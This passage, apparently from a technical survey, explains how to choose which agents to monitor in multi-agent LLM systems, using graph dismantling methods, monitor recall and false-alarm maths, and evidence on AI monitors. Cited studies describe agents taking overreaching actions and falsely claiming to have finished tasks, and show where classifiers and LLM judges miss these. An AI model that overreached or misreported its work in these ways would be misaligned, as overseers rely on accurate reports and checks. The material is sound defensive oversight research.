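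A deeper problem for finding faults is that the theorem compares two runs of a system in which each node follows the same rules both times, but a broken agent follows different rules. If A starts misreading prices and R ignores A's reports, observing R will never reveal the error.

A pass-or-fail record may also carry too little information. *Theoretical approaches* describes a gene network in sea squirt development in which a single gene, FoxD-a/b, forms a feedback vertex set. The embryo has 13 patterns of gene activity at the stage studied, but an on-or-off reading of one gene can distinguish only two. Either biologists need to measure the gene's exact level, or the network map lacks some links. Similarly, an operator who records only whether R's output passed a check may need to record more detail, or the map of the agent network may lack some links.

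The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for LLM agents as people currently build them, but it does give a reason to consider a feedback vertex set when choosing what to read. Part of the set may be enough. Newby and colleagues built nine networks of at least 30 nodes, whose feedback vertex sets had five to nine members, and tried 100 sets of rules on each network. They ranked parts of each feedback vertex set by how easily influence could spread from them. Almost every top-ranked group of three nodes steered the network under at least 90 percent of the rule sets. But they chose rules typical of biology and say it is unclear whether the method works for other kinds of network.

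### Choosing which outputs to read

A more direct approach is to measure how faults show up in each output, then choose the outputs that best distinguish the faults. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) does this with a method from manufacturing, where engineers place sensors along a production line to find which station introduced a defect.

They divide a run into stages, such as one exchange between a coordinator and a worker, and turn each stage's output into a short list of numbers. In outline, the model is

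condition at stage k = F × (condition at the stage before) + effect of new information + effect of any new fault + noise,
output at stage k = visible part of that condition + noise.

The condition is a list of numbers that summarizes the state of the work, and the operator may see only part of it. The matrix F describes how much of an earlier error carries over into the next stage. After fitting the model to runs without faults, the team can calculate how a fault at any stage should affect every later output.

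One way to choose a limited number of outputs is to add up a matrix of information from each and look for the set whose total has the largest determinant. The determinant is large when the outputs distinguish many faults, and adding an output that repeats another's information barely changes it.

Suppose the operator of the refund service wants to distinguish a wrong price from A from an arithmetic slip by R. Either fault changes X's payment in the same way, so the matrix for X's output has a 1 in all four places, and its determinant is 1×1 − 1×1 = 0. The two faults also change R's output in the same way, so adding R's matrix to X's gives a determinant of 2×2 − 2×2 = 0. Only A's fault changes A's output, so adding A's matrix to X's raises only the top-left entry to 2, and the determinant becomes 2×1 − 1×1 = 1. The operator should therefore read A's output, even though A is in none of the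 smallest sets for the other four goals.

The experiments used existing transcripts. In Magentic-One, a coordinator directs a web searcher, a programmer and a computer terminal. Reading 10 percent of the stages in its transcripts located failures as accurately as reading all of them. For BFCL, a collection of runs in which a single agent calls tools, reading more stages improved accuracy.

Even with full observation, the method named the exact faulty step in only 39 percent of the Magentic-One failures and 38 percent of the BFCL failures. The best of three ways of prompting GPT-5.5 found it in 32 and 17 percent, and random guessing in 14 and 12 percent. The Magentic-One result comes from only 54 failed runs, and a tenth of the stages is not the same as a tenth of the agents.

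Modelling how errors spread improved accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed that part of the model by setting F to zero, accuracy fell from 38 to 28 percent on BFCL, but by only about three points on Magentic-One. Reading more outputs can also make a fault harder to locate. In AEGIS, a third collection of runs, hiding the outputs of certain agents improved accuracy because those outputs obscured the signs of the fault.

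The model also shows how far these systems are from meeting the theorem's conditions. It needs random noise at every stage, and for Magentic-One it treats the coordinator's initial plan as a state that never decays and can influence every later stage. A mistake in that plan would persist however long the run lasted.

### Matching the goal to the harm

The operator should first consider the worst thing the system could do and whether anyone could undo it. If the main risk is an irreversible action, such as a payment or the release of faulty code, the operator should put a separator in front of the executors. If the damage comes from errors that seem confirmed when they return, or from messages that circulate and run up costs, the monitors should break every directed loop. A limit on reach makes sense when each additional corrupted agent does further harm, and a vertex cover makes sense when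 agents might coordinate without being observed. Detection alone is enough only if the harm builds up slowly and someone can repair it once they know where it began.

When more than one of these applies and the budget is short, the irreversible harm should come first. In the refund service, the first monitor goes on R and the second on P. Together they limit each fault to a single unmonitored agent, and they cover every message if they also read their agents' inputs.

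## Computing the set of agents to monitor

Once the operator knows what the monitors must cut, the right way to choose which agents to monitor depends mostly on how many agents the network has. With a few dozen, a computer can find a smallest set and prove that no smaller one exists, so the operator doesn't need the results about very large networks. With thousands, the operator has to rely on heuristics, which usually find a small set but can't prove that it is the smallest.

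### Exact answers for tens of agents

The simplest exact method tries every agent, then every pair, and so on until some set meets the goal. A network of 50 agents has about 2.4 million sets of five or fewer, so the search is quick if the smallest such set is that small, but it is impractical if the smallest set has 20 agents. *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits the brute-force option in its software to networks of at most 30 nodes.

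If the goal is to break loops, the operator can first strip away leaves, as in the earlier test for loops. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling*, prove that this doesn't change which decycling sets are smallest. Stripping shrinks the refund service from seven agents to five. About three quarters of the nodes remain in random networks with a mean degree of 3, but 97 percent remained in a network of school friendships. Stripping isn't safe if the goal is to limit the size of pieces, because the leaves count towards C.

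An integer program can handle larger cases. It consists of whole-number decisions, a total to minimise and a list of linear conditions, and standard solvers can rule out huge groups of combinations without trying each one. Let x_i be 1 if agent i gets a monitor and 0 if not, and let c_i be the cost of that monitor. To break every directed loop,

minimise the sum of c_i × x_i over all agents,
with the x_i around each directed cycle adding up to at least 1.

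The refund service has three such conditions: x_P + x_A + x_R ≥ 1, and the same with B or C in place of A. If all monitors cost the same, the solver returns P or R.

A larger network can have too many cycles to list. The operator can start with the conditions for a few cycles, solve the program, look for a cycle that contains no selected agent, add its condition and solve again. When no such cycle is left, the answer is optimal, because no cheaper set meets even the shorter list of conditions.

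To limit how many agents one fault can corrupt, the program also needs to track where faults go. Let y_ij be 1 if a fault that starts in agent i can corrupt agent j. The total to minimise stays the same, and the conditions become

y_ii ≥ 1 − x_i for every agent i,
y_ik ≥ y_ij − x_k for every starting agent i and every link j→k,
sum of y_ij over all j ≤ C for every agent i.

The first line counts an unmonitored agent as corrupted by its own fault. The second passes the fault along each link unless the receiver has a monitor, and the third sets the limit. In this version, faults spread only in the direction of the links, so for ordinary dismantling the operator enters every link in both directions. With 50 agents and 150 directed links, there are 2,500 values of y and 7,500 conditions from the second line, which is usually manageable.

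It is easy to add further requirements, such as that the check must happen before X receives its instructions. For this one, the operator sets x_X = 0 and y_iX = 0 for every agent i other than X. The solver then has to choose R, because otherwise R's own faults would reach X.

### Collective influence

For networks too large to solve exactly, one option is the score that led Morone and Makse to their "weak nodes". This score, the collective influence of node i at radius ℓ, is

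CI_ℓ(i) = (k_i − 1) × sum of (k_j − 1) over all nodes j exactly ℓ links away,

where k is a node's degree. The procedure removes the node with the highest score, lowers the degrees of its neighbours by one, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the giant component is gone. Radius 0 amounts to removing the node with the most links each time.

| Agent | Degree | Score at radius 1 | Score at radius 2 |
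|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 × (0+1+1+1+4) = 28 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| R | 5 | 4 × (1+1+1+4+0) = 28 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Each worker | 2 | 1 × (4+4) = 8 | 1 × (0+1+1+0) = 2 |
| I and X | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At radius 1, P and R tie at 28. Removing either one breaks every loop, so the method finds a smallest decycling set. But if the goal is to leave no piece of more than two agents, the method fails at the next step. With P gone, R is the centre of a star whose other members are all leaves. R should be removed next, but every remaining agent scores 0, so the score doesn't distinguish R from the others.

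Radius 2 gives a worse answer. The only agent two links from P is X, which has no onward links, so P scores 0, and so does R. The procedure removes two workers first and needs three removals to break every loop. Morone and Makse expect larger radii to give better results as long as the radius doesn't exceed the longest distance in the network, which here is three links. That expectation comes from the theory of large networks, so on a small one an operator should try several radii.

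Zdeborová, Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Fast and simple decycling and dismantling of networks*, point out another flaw in the score. Suppose an agent directs 50 others, each with one assistant of its own, and a single link from the directing agent connects the group to the rest of the network. The directing agent scores at least 50 × 50 = 2,500 at radius 1, even though it lies on no loop and removing it would therefore break none.

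### CoreHD

Zdeborová and colleagues avoid this by considering only nodes that survive the stripping. Their algorithm, CoreHD, works as follows:

1. Strip away leaves and isolated nodes until only the 2-core remains.
2. Remove the node with the most links inside the 2-core, choosing at random if several tie.
3. Strip again, and return to step 2 unless nothing is left.
4. Break up any trees that are still too large.

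On the refund service, step 1 strips I and X. P and R now have four links each and the workers have two, so step 2 removes P or R at random. Stripping again deletes everything else, so decycling takes only one removal. If the limit is two agents per piece, step 4 then removes whichever of P and R step 2 did not remove.

If the operator can place only one monitor, neither method can be used to choose between P and R. Swapping P with R and I with X in the undirected drawing gives the same network, so any formula that uses only this drawing must score P and R equally. The drawing doesn't show that X pays out money and gets its instructions from R, which would break the tie.

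### Belief propagation and Min-Sum

CoreHD and collective influence use node degrees, while belief-propagation decimation estimates how likely each node is to belong to a small decycling set, based on the same calculation for its neighbours. It limits loops by assigning each remaining node one of its links, so that every link between two remaining nodes is assigned to at least one of them. Each connected piece that remains then has no more links than nodes, so it contains at most one loop, which removing one more node can break.

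For ordinary networks, the equations that Li and colleagues use in their work on long loops reduce to

q_i = e^(−β) / (e^(−β) + ∑_j ∏_(k≠j) Q_k),

where q_i is the estimated chance that node i should go. The sum runs over i's neighbours j, and the product over all its other neighbours k. Q_k is the chance that k is either removed or assigned its link to i, calculated as if that link imposed no condition. Each term in the sum covers one link that i could be assigned. All of i's other links then have to be taken care of from the far end. A larger β puts a higher price on removals.

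The algorithm starts with guesses for the Q values and recalculates them from one another until they settle. It then removes the nodes with the highest q, typically 1 percent of the network or less, and repeats both steps on the remaining network until it has no loops.

The Min-Sum method of Braunstein and colleagues has three stages. The first also finds a decycling set, but it uses the stripping test. Each removed node gets the time 0, and every other node gets the number of the round in which stripping deletes it. If the operator removes R from the refund service, R gets 0; I, X and the workers get 1; and P gets 2. A node that stripping deletes has a time one higher than the second-largest time among its neighbours, or a time of 1 if it has fewer than two neighbours. For example, P's time is 2 because its neighbours have the times 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.

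This rule turns a question about the whole network into conditions that involve only neighbours. The algorithm looks for times that obey the rule with as few zeros as possible. For each link and each possible time, it calculates the fewest removals needed on one side of the link, using the same figures from the links further out. A node joins the decycling set if time 0 requires the fewest removals. The result is exact on a tree but an estimate on a network with loops, where the figures may never converge. If they don't, Braunstein and colleagues gradually push each node towards its current best time.

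### Breaking the trees and putting agents back

The second stage of Min-Sum breaks up the trees that are still too large. An exact method takes time proportional to the number of nodes times C². Braunstein and colleagues normally use a faster method, which repeatedly takes the largest tree and removes the node that makes that tree's largest remaining piece as small as possible. In their tests, it did almost as well as the exact method.

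The third stage puts back nodes whose removal wasn't needed. At each step, it returns the node that would end up in the smallest piece, and it stops when any further return would exceed the size limit. In the earlier example of 100 teams of ten, CoreHD would remove 800 of the 1,000 agents to break every loop, leaving two in each team. With a limit of nine agents per piece, reinsertion puts back 700 of the 800. The remaining 100 removals are the minimum, since each team must lose at least one agent.

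The stages come in this order because removals can't simply be judged one at a time. In the refund service, removing P shrinks the largest piece by two agents, from seven to five. Removing R afterwards shrinks it by four, from five to one. Hu and colleagues note that greedy methods have none of the usual guarantees here, because a removal can be worth more once others are in place.

### How close the heuristics come

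The table compares the methods on large random networks with a mean degree of 3.5. The figures come from Zdeborová and colleagues and from Braunstein and colleagues, except those for random choice, which come from the earlier formula.

| Method | Share removed | Monitors per 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 71.4% | 714 |
| Most links first, updated after each removal | 22.3% | 223 |
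| Collective influence | 20.1–20.6% | 201–206 |
| CoreHD | 18.3–18.5% | 183–185 |
| Belief-propagation decimation | 17.8% | 178 |
| Min-Sum | 17.8% | 178 |
| Predicted optimum | 17.5% | 175 |

Almost all of the saving in monitors comes from choosing nodes by their links, whichever method is used. Replacing CoreHD with either of the best methods saves about six more monitors per 1,000 agents. The extra computing time is substantial for huge networks. On one with 200 million nodes, CoreHD took 64 minutes and belief-propagation decimation took 23.5 hours.

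The gap between algorithms also depends on the network. In *Dismantling Efficiency and Network Fractality*, belief-propagation decimation needed fewer removals than collective influence in every case. The gap was widest in certain networks whose extra links joined only nodes within eight steps of each other, and much narrower when those links could join any two nodes. An agent system whose departments mostly communicate with neighbouring departments may be more like the first kind.

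On the Twitter network, Min-Sum needed to remove 3.4 percent of the nodes and collective influence 5.6 percent. Most of that difference is due to reinsertion, which the collective influence figure doesn't include. Braunstein and colleagues report that adding it cuts the collective influence set by 32 percent, which would bring it down to about 3.8 percent of the nodes. On a YouTube network of 1.13 million nodes, Min-Sum needed more nodes than collective influence before reinsertion, at 5.67 against 5.12 percent. After reinsertion they were almost level, at 3.97 and 4.03 percent. An operator whose agents work in close groups should run reinsertion after whichever method they use.

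For a few hundred or a few thousand agents, simulated annealing may be better still. It starts from any set of nodes, repeatedly adds or drops a random node, and keeps the change if it lowers a weighted sum of the set's size and the size of the largest piece. It sometimes keeps a change that raises this sum, but less often as the run goes on. Slow annealing did better than Min-Sum on random networks of about 1,000 nodes. On a highly clustered network of 10,000 nodes, it did about 30 percent better than every other method that Braunstein and colleagues tried. It becomes too slow for very large networks, but no agent system yet described is close to that size.

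An operator can also calculate a lower limit for their own network, by the same counting of links as in the earlier example of agents with three links each. For a network of N nodes and M links,

sum of (k_i − 1) over the decycling set ≥ M − N + 1.

For the refund service, the right-hand side is 9 − 7 + 1 = 3. P contributes 4, so removing it alone could be enough, whereas reaching 3 with workers alone would require all three, since each contributes 1. Adding the values of k − 1 from the highest down until they reach the required total gives a lower bound on the number of removals. On large random networks with a mean degree of 3.5, this bound is 14.1 percent of the agents. A heuristic that returns 180 monitors for 1,000 such agents is therefore at most about 40 above the minimum needed to break every loop.

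### Two comparisons from November 2026

Most published tests use networks much larger than today's agent systems. Hu and colleagues tested ten networks of each type and size, with 100 to 800 nodes and a mean degree of about 8. This table gives the share of nodes that each method had to remove from the 800-node networks to leave no connected piece with more than eight nodes.

| Method | Network with hubs | Random network | Clustered network |
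|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 93.1% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| Most links first | 47.6% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| CoreHD | 46.7% | 60.5% | 70.0% |
| Collective influence, radius 1 | 37.9% | 55.1% | 60.3% |

At this density, even the smallest set found for a random network includes more than half of the agents. Collective influence also clearly beats CoreHD here, the reverse of what Zdeborová and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues ran collective influence from its original code but CoreHD from a rewritten version. Another is that they limited pieces to eight nodes, while the older test allowed 500. In Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay's comparison, the two methods' results differed by at most 1.5 percentage points on all four types of network. Each method in the table took less than two seconds, so an operator can run them all and keep the smallest set.

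Hu and colleagues also tested eleven real communication networks. In ten of them, collective influence had to remove 48 to 56 percent of the nodes, and they describe this fraction of about one half as nearly universal. It is probably this high largely because they allowed remaining pieces of at most 1 percent of the network. Nine of the eleven networks had fewer than 100 nodes, so in those no two remaining nodes could be linked. This is the vertex cover problem, a much stricter goal than confining a failure to a small team. The exception was a network of 127 nodes and 129 links, which is almost a tree and required removing only 8 percent of the nodes.

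Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay tried to improve decycling with collective influence. Their method searches the 2-core for loops and notes the two nodes where the search closed each loop. It removes the one with the highest score among all these nodes, strips the network again, and repeats. On random networks of 500 nodes with a mean degree of 3, it removed 19.1 percent of the nodes to bring the largest piece below 5 percent of the network. CoreHD removed 19.3 percent, and the difference is well within the variation between networks.

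In a test of the method's separate parts, comparing all the loops before choosing one to break, instead of breaking the first one the search found, improved the result by 1.07 percentage points. Using collective influence, which gives the method its name, instead of plain degree improved it by only another 0.06 points. On a second family of random networks, collective influence made the result 0.74 points worse than degree did.

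For a small system, their most useful result may be the gain from breaking the trees exactly. After each decycling method, they replaced the usual last step, which removed nodes by collective influence, with the exact method for breaking trees. The total share of nodes removed fell from 19.1 to 16.8 percent for their own method and from 19.3 to 16.7 percent for CoreHD. For 500 agents, that is about 12 fewer monitors, whereas switching between the better decycling methods changed the total by one or two. They conclude that decycling decides the outcome because it accounts for 86 to 90 percent of removals when the exact method is used for the last step. That is true of the total, but an operator who already uses a good decycling method has more to gain from improving the last step.

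### Why a bound for loops gives no bound for pieces

Some decycling algorithms guarantee a limit on the size of the set they return. One in Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay's comparison always returns a set at most twice as large as the smallest decycling set. It also did well in practice, removing 14.8 percent of the nodes to break every loop, compared with 14.4 percent for CoreHD.

The same set is not guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the best dismantling set, because a decycling set can be too small to dismantle the network. For a chain of 1,000 agents, the algorithm correctly returns an empty set and leaves a single piece of 1,000. In the tests on random networks, the largest piece still held about 68 percent of the nodes after the algorithm had broken every loop.

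A decycling set can also be far too large. For the 100 teams, even the smallest decycling set is eight times the size of the best dismantling set. Breaking up the remaining trees doesn't help. The ratio grows with team size, so no fixed factor bounds it in every case.

The factor of two approximately holds for dismantling in large random networks with few short loops, where the smallest decycling and dismantling sets are nearly the same size. Networks of agents that work in teams are unlikely to have so few short loops.

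### When some monitors cost more than others

So far, we have counted every monitor equally. In the refund service, P sends three questions in each round and R sends one result. If the operator pays for each message checked, monitoring P costs 3 per round and monitoring R costs 1, which breaks the tie in favor of R.

Monitoring several minor agents can also cost less than monitoring one central agent. Suppose a person monitors R for 10 per round, an LLM monitors P for 4, and simple rules check each worker for 1. The cheapest way to break every loop is now to monitor all three workers, for a total of 3, although R's own mistakes can still reach X.

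The integer programs already include costs, and Min-Sum can include them by using c_i instead of 1 as the cost of giving node i the time 0. A rough adjustment for collective influence is to divide each node's score by its cost. In this example, each worker then scores 8, P scores 7 and R scores 2.8. Repeatedly removing the top node and recalculating the scores selects all three workers, which is the optimum here, but this method isn't guaranteed to find the optimum in general.

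*Generalized Network Dismantling* (2018), by Ren and colleagues, presents a method designed for unequal costs. It repeats these steps until every piece is small enough:

1. Take the largest piece, and weight each link by the monitoring costs of the agents at its two ends.
2. Calculate a number for each agent so that agents joined by heavily weighted links tend to get similar numbers. These numbers come from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the weights.
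3. Split the piece into agents with positive and negative numbers.
4. Among the links that cross the split, find the cheapest set of agents that touches them all, and remove that set.

*Human Trafficking in Mexico* (2022) applies the same steps to a criminal network. Step 4 is a vertex cover problem in which every link joins one side to the other, so the flow calculation from the previous section can solve it exactly. According to Hu and colleagues, research on variants of the method consistently finds that step 4 matters more than the quality of the split.

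On real networks, Ren and colleagues' method beat earlier methods when nodes had different costs, and did about as well or better when costs were equal. In the 800-node benchmark, where all costs were equal, its results were within 2.5 percentage points of those from collective influence on all three types of network.

The lower limit for decycling also shows that a small set of monitors can have to check a large share of messages. In a network of 1,000 agents with 1,750 links and a decycling set of 178 agents, the formula implies that the degrees in that set add up to at least 929, out of 3,500 for the whole network. If every link carries the same traffic in each direction, the 18 percent of agents with monitors send more than a quarter of all messages. An operator who pays per message checked therefore saves less than the number of monitors suggests.

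### Choosing among nearly equal sets

A single run returns one of the many nearly equal sets more or less arbitrarily. CoreHD breaks ties at random, while Min-Sum adds tiny random weights so that one set has the lowest total. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay's code breaks some ties by choosing the node with the lowest label. With alphabetical labels, such a rule would always pick P over R and leave the payments exposed.

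The operator should therefore impose any strict requirements before running the algorithm. To require a monitor on R, the operator removes R from the graph and computes the set for the remaining agents. To rule out monitoring an agent, the operator gives it an infinite cost, as Braunstein and colleagues did to bar certain nodes from removal.

The operator can run a randomised method many times and compare whole sets. In the earlier experiment with 1,000 runs, combining the agents that appeared most often gave a worse set than most single runs. For each set, the operator can follow the arrows from every agent and count how many others a fault there would corrupt, giving more weight to links that transmit errors more often. If two sets still tie, the one that shares more monitors with the current placement costs less to install.

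The arrows may also show that some monitors aren't needed. The operator can remove each one in turn, recount the agents each fault can reach, and leave the monitor off if the limit still holds. With a limit of three agents, undirected dismantling puts monitors on both P and R. When faults are traced along the arrows, P's monitor alone keeps each one to three agents, so R's could be removed. But a wrong price from A could then reach X again, so the operator has to set the requirement to protect X before this step.

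## Allowing for monitors that miss failures and raise false alarms

The placement methods treat a monitored agent as deleted, but a real monitor lets some of the agent's bad messages through. Each miss can join two pieces of the network that the placement should keep apart, so the placement no longer guarantees that at most C agents will be corrupted.

Percolation theory can still describe monitors that miss failures. Pei and colleagues explain that if each link transmits a failure independently, the spread is equivalent to deleting links at random and seeing which agents stay connected. A perfect monitor deletes all of an agent's outgoing links, while a monitor with a recall of 0.9 deletes each one with a probability of 0.9.

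### How much recall containment takes

Let R0 be the reproduction number without monitors. Call a message "spreading" if it would corrupt its receiver, and let f be the share of spreading messages that monitored agents send. If the monitors have recall r, they stop a share fr of all spreading messages, so the reproduction number falls to

R = R0 × (1 − fr).

Containment requires R to be at most 1, so fr must be at least 1 − 1/R0. If R0 is 3, for example, fr must be at least two thirds. The table gives the smallest f that meets this condition.

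| Recall | R0 = 1.5 | R0 = 2 | R0 = 3 | R0 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 56% | 74% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 63% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 83% | impossible | impossible |

Monitors with recall r can contain a reproduction number of at most 1/(1 − r), even if every agent has a monitor (f = 1). That limit is 10 for a recall of 0.9 and 2.5 for a recall of 0.6.

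An operator should set f well above the minimum. In a large network, a failure with R below 1 corrupts 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first. If R0 is 3 and recall is 0.9, that average is 40 agents when f is 75 percent and 3.4 when f is 85 percent.

Recall in this formula counts only the bad messages that a monitor stops, so a monitor that only writes warnings to a log has a recall of zero. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In a third of them, something detected the fault, but the faulty information was never removed. The sample leaves out runs that a correction saved, so it can't show how often detection works.

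### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes that failures mix evenly through the network, so that monitored agents send the same share of the messages that spread them, wherever the failures have reached. Suppose 1,000 agents work in ten equal departments that never message each other, and every agent in eight of the departments has a monitor with a recall of 0.9. With an R0 of 3, the formula gives a reproduction number of 0.84, which is low enough for a failure to die out, but in the two departments without monitors the number is still 3.

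The formula can also be too pessimistic. If every link in the refund service transmits, a failure grows by a factor of 1.44 per step. R sends about 36 percent of the messages that spread it, so by the formula a monitor on R would need a recall of 0.85. A recall of two thirds is enough, because every loop passes through R. If the monitor has recall r, one trip round the loop turns one corruption into 3 × (1 − r), which is no more than 1 when r is at least two thirds.

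The matrix that Niu and colleagues use avoids the mixing assumption. The operator multiplies the entries for each monitored sender by 1 − r, then recalculates the largest eigenvalue.

Both calculations also assume that misses are independent of one another and of how likely a message is to spread. If the most persuasive errors are also the hardest to catch, r is lower for the errors most likely to spread.

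### Repeated passes and false alarms

Loops give a bad message several chances to get past the same monitor. In the $480 kettle case, the wrong price stays on file, so R can send it out again in every round. If the monitor on R misses 30 percent of bad messages and each check is independent, the chance that it misses at least one of five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

A bad message gets past five monitors in a row on a single path only if all five miss it. If each monitor independently misses 30% of bad messages, this happens 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400. When a monitor catches a bad message, it should also get the source corrected, so that the agent doesn't keep sending the same error until the monitors miss it.

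False alarms build up in the same way. If a monitor wrongly stops 2 percent of good messages and a task involves 50 of them, it stops at least one in 64 percent of tasks (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). When bad messages are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is good. If one message in 1,000 is bad, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 catches 90 of the 100 bad messages in every 100,000 but also stops about 2,000 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 is real.

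A central agent is the best place for a monitor because its errors reach many other agents, but false alarms are also most disruptive there. The agent sends many messages that could trigger a false alarm, and each alarm can hold up everyone waiting for its output. In the refund service, a false alarm at R stops the whole case, while one at A delays one of three findings.

A simple estimate of what a monitor is worth per message is

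b × r × H − (1 − b) × a × D − c,

where b is the share of messages that are bad, H is the harm from one of them, a is the false-alarm rate, D is the cost of a false alarm and c is the cost of a check. Suppose one message in 1,000 would cause an overpayment of $432, as in the kettle case. With a recall of 0.9, the monitor saves about 39 cents per message. If each check costs 1 cent and software can clear a false alarm for 50 cents, the monitor costs only 2 cents per message. If clearing the alarm takes $20 of a person's time, the cost rises to 41 cents and the monitor loses money.

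The estimate omits traffic because more traffic through an agent multiplies every term by the same factor. A central position makes a monitor more worthwhile only if it raises H by more than it raises D and the cost of checking.

### What current monitors catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passes each action through a classifier before carrying it out. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a test with 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 89 percent of them, while human testers who had to approve each command blocked 13.6 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. With a recall of 0.136, people checking every message could contain a spreading failure only if its reproduction number were at most 1.16.

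Errors that look like ordinary work are harder to catch. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Each monitor's score is how often it rates a false claim as more suspicious than a true one, so guessing scores 0.5. On tau2-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks, no pairing of five LLM judges with five prompting methods scored above 0.65, because the judges took confident closing language as a sign of success. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks, and detectors of this kind caught four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same number of flags.

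A monitor's input can matter more than its model. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. An LLM that saw only the customer's request and the final reply seemed to catch between 34 and 76 percent of four kinds of fault. These faults didn't change the reply, so the LLM saw the same text as in the clean runs and flagged those just as often, which means its apparent recall was only its false-alarm rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

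A monitor on R has the same problem if it reads R's approval for $480 but not the order record. An operator should also run the monitor on a clean copy of each test case to measure the false-alarm rate, since recall means little without it.

Even careful measurements of a monitor's performance may become outdated. In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) similarly conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. An operator who moves the agents to a newer model should therefore measure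 recall again, even if the monitors stay the same.

The choice of test cases is another source of error. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

### When the monitor makes the same mistake

Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. If both misread 03/04 as 4 March, the monitor approves a message it should block.

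Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose an agent and its monitor each accept 10 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1 percent, and the monitor catches 90 percent of the agent's mistakes. If ρ is 0.36, both accept 4.2 percent, and the monitor catches only 58 percent. By the containment formula, that takes an R0 of 3 from manageable to impossible.

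That value of ρ is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average for pairs from different families was 0.26, which would raise the monitor's recall in this example to 67 percent, so using another developer's model looks like an easy improvement.

In their data, however, pairing models from different families hardly helped. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent under one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent under another. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and accuracy mattered at least as much. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so it is better to test a proposed monitor on the agent's actual mistakes than to rely on its having a different developer. Both models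 in the study judged fixed claims, and a model checking another's own writing may do worse.

More accurate monitors don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tests copies of one model as observers of a teammate in the card game Hanabi. Copies of the small model GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong at once about as often as predicted from the difficulty of the cases and the model's accuracy. Copies of the stronger Opus 5.5 were all wrong at once 1.66 times as often as predicted.

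Gorbett and colleagues also have a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks both models, separately, about a claim and its opposite, such as whether a purchase was more than 30 days ago and whether it was not. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check found 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't find the date mistake, because both models would consistently give the same wrong answer.

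### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor can catch what the first one misses. If each misses 30 percent of bad messages independently, both miss 9 percent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of what happens when copies are not independent. With probability ρ they all succeed or fail together, and otherwise they act independently. If we apply this to k monitors that each miss a share m of bad messages, the chance that all of them miss is

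ρ × m + (1 − ρ) × mᵏ.

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, two monitors together miss 17 percent of failures and three miss 14 percent. Adding more monitors cannot bring the miss rate below 12 percent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit for agents that extract information from the same evidence, which neither more copies nor more varied prompts can overcome. A second monitor that looks up the order record would help the refund service more than another model reading the same text.

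If either of two monitors can block a message, false alarms nearly double compared with using one. Two monitors that each independently stop 2 percent of good messages would stop at least one good message in 87 percent of tasks with 50 good messages.

The alternative is to block a message only if both monitors object. Claude Code's classifier works roughly like this, with a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reviews what the first one flags. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, while both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4 percent. In a task of 50 independent actions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99 percent with the first stage alone and 18 percent with both. But adding the second stage also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. These shares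 are based on only 52 overreaching actions, so the true figure for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

The second design suits messages that someone can correct later. For messages to an executor, where the effects of a miss may be irreversible, letting either monitor block the message is safer, despite the delays.

### Pulling agents towards the truth

An operator can try to correct agents' false beliefs instead of blocking bad messages. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) calculates where to place "correctors", which pull an agent towards the truth with limited strength.

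In this model, each agent's belief is a number, such as a price. Every round, agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, a common pull of strength κ draws them all towards the truth, and faults push some of them away. Once the beliefs settle, the agents' errors are

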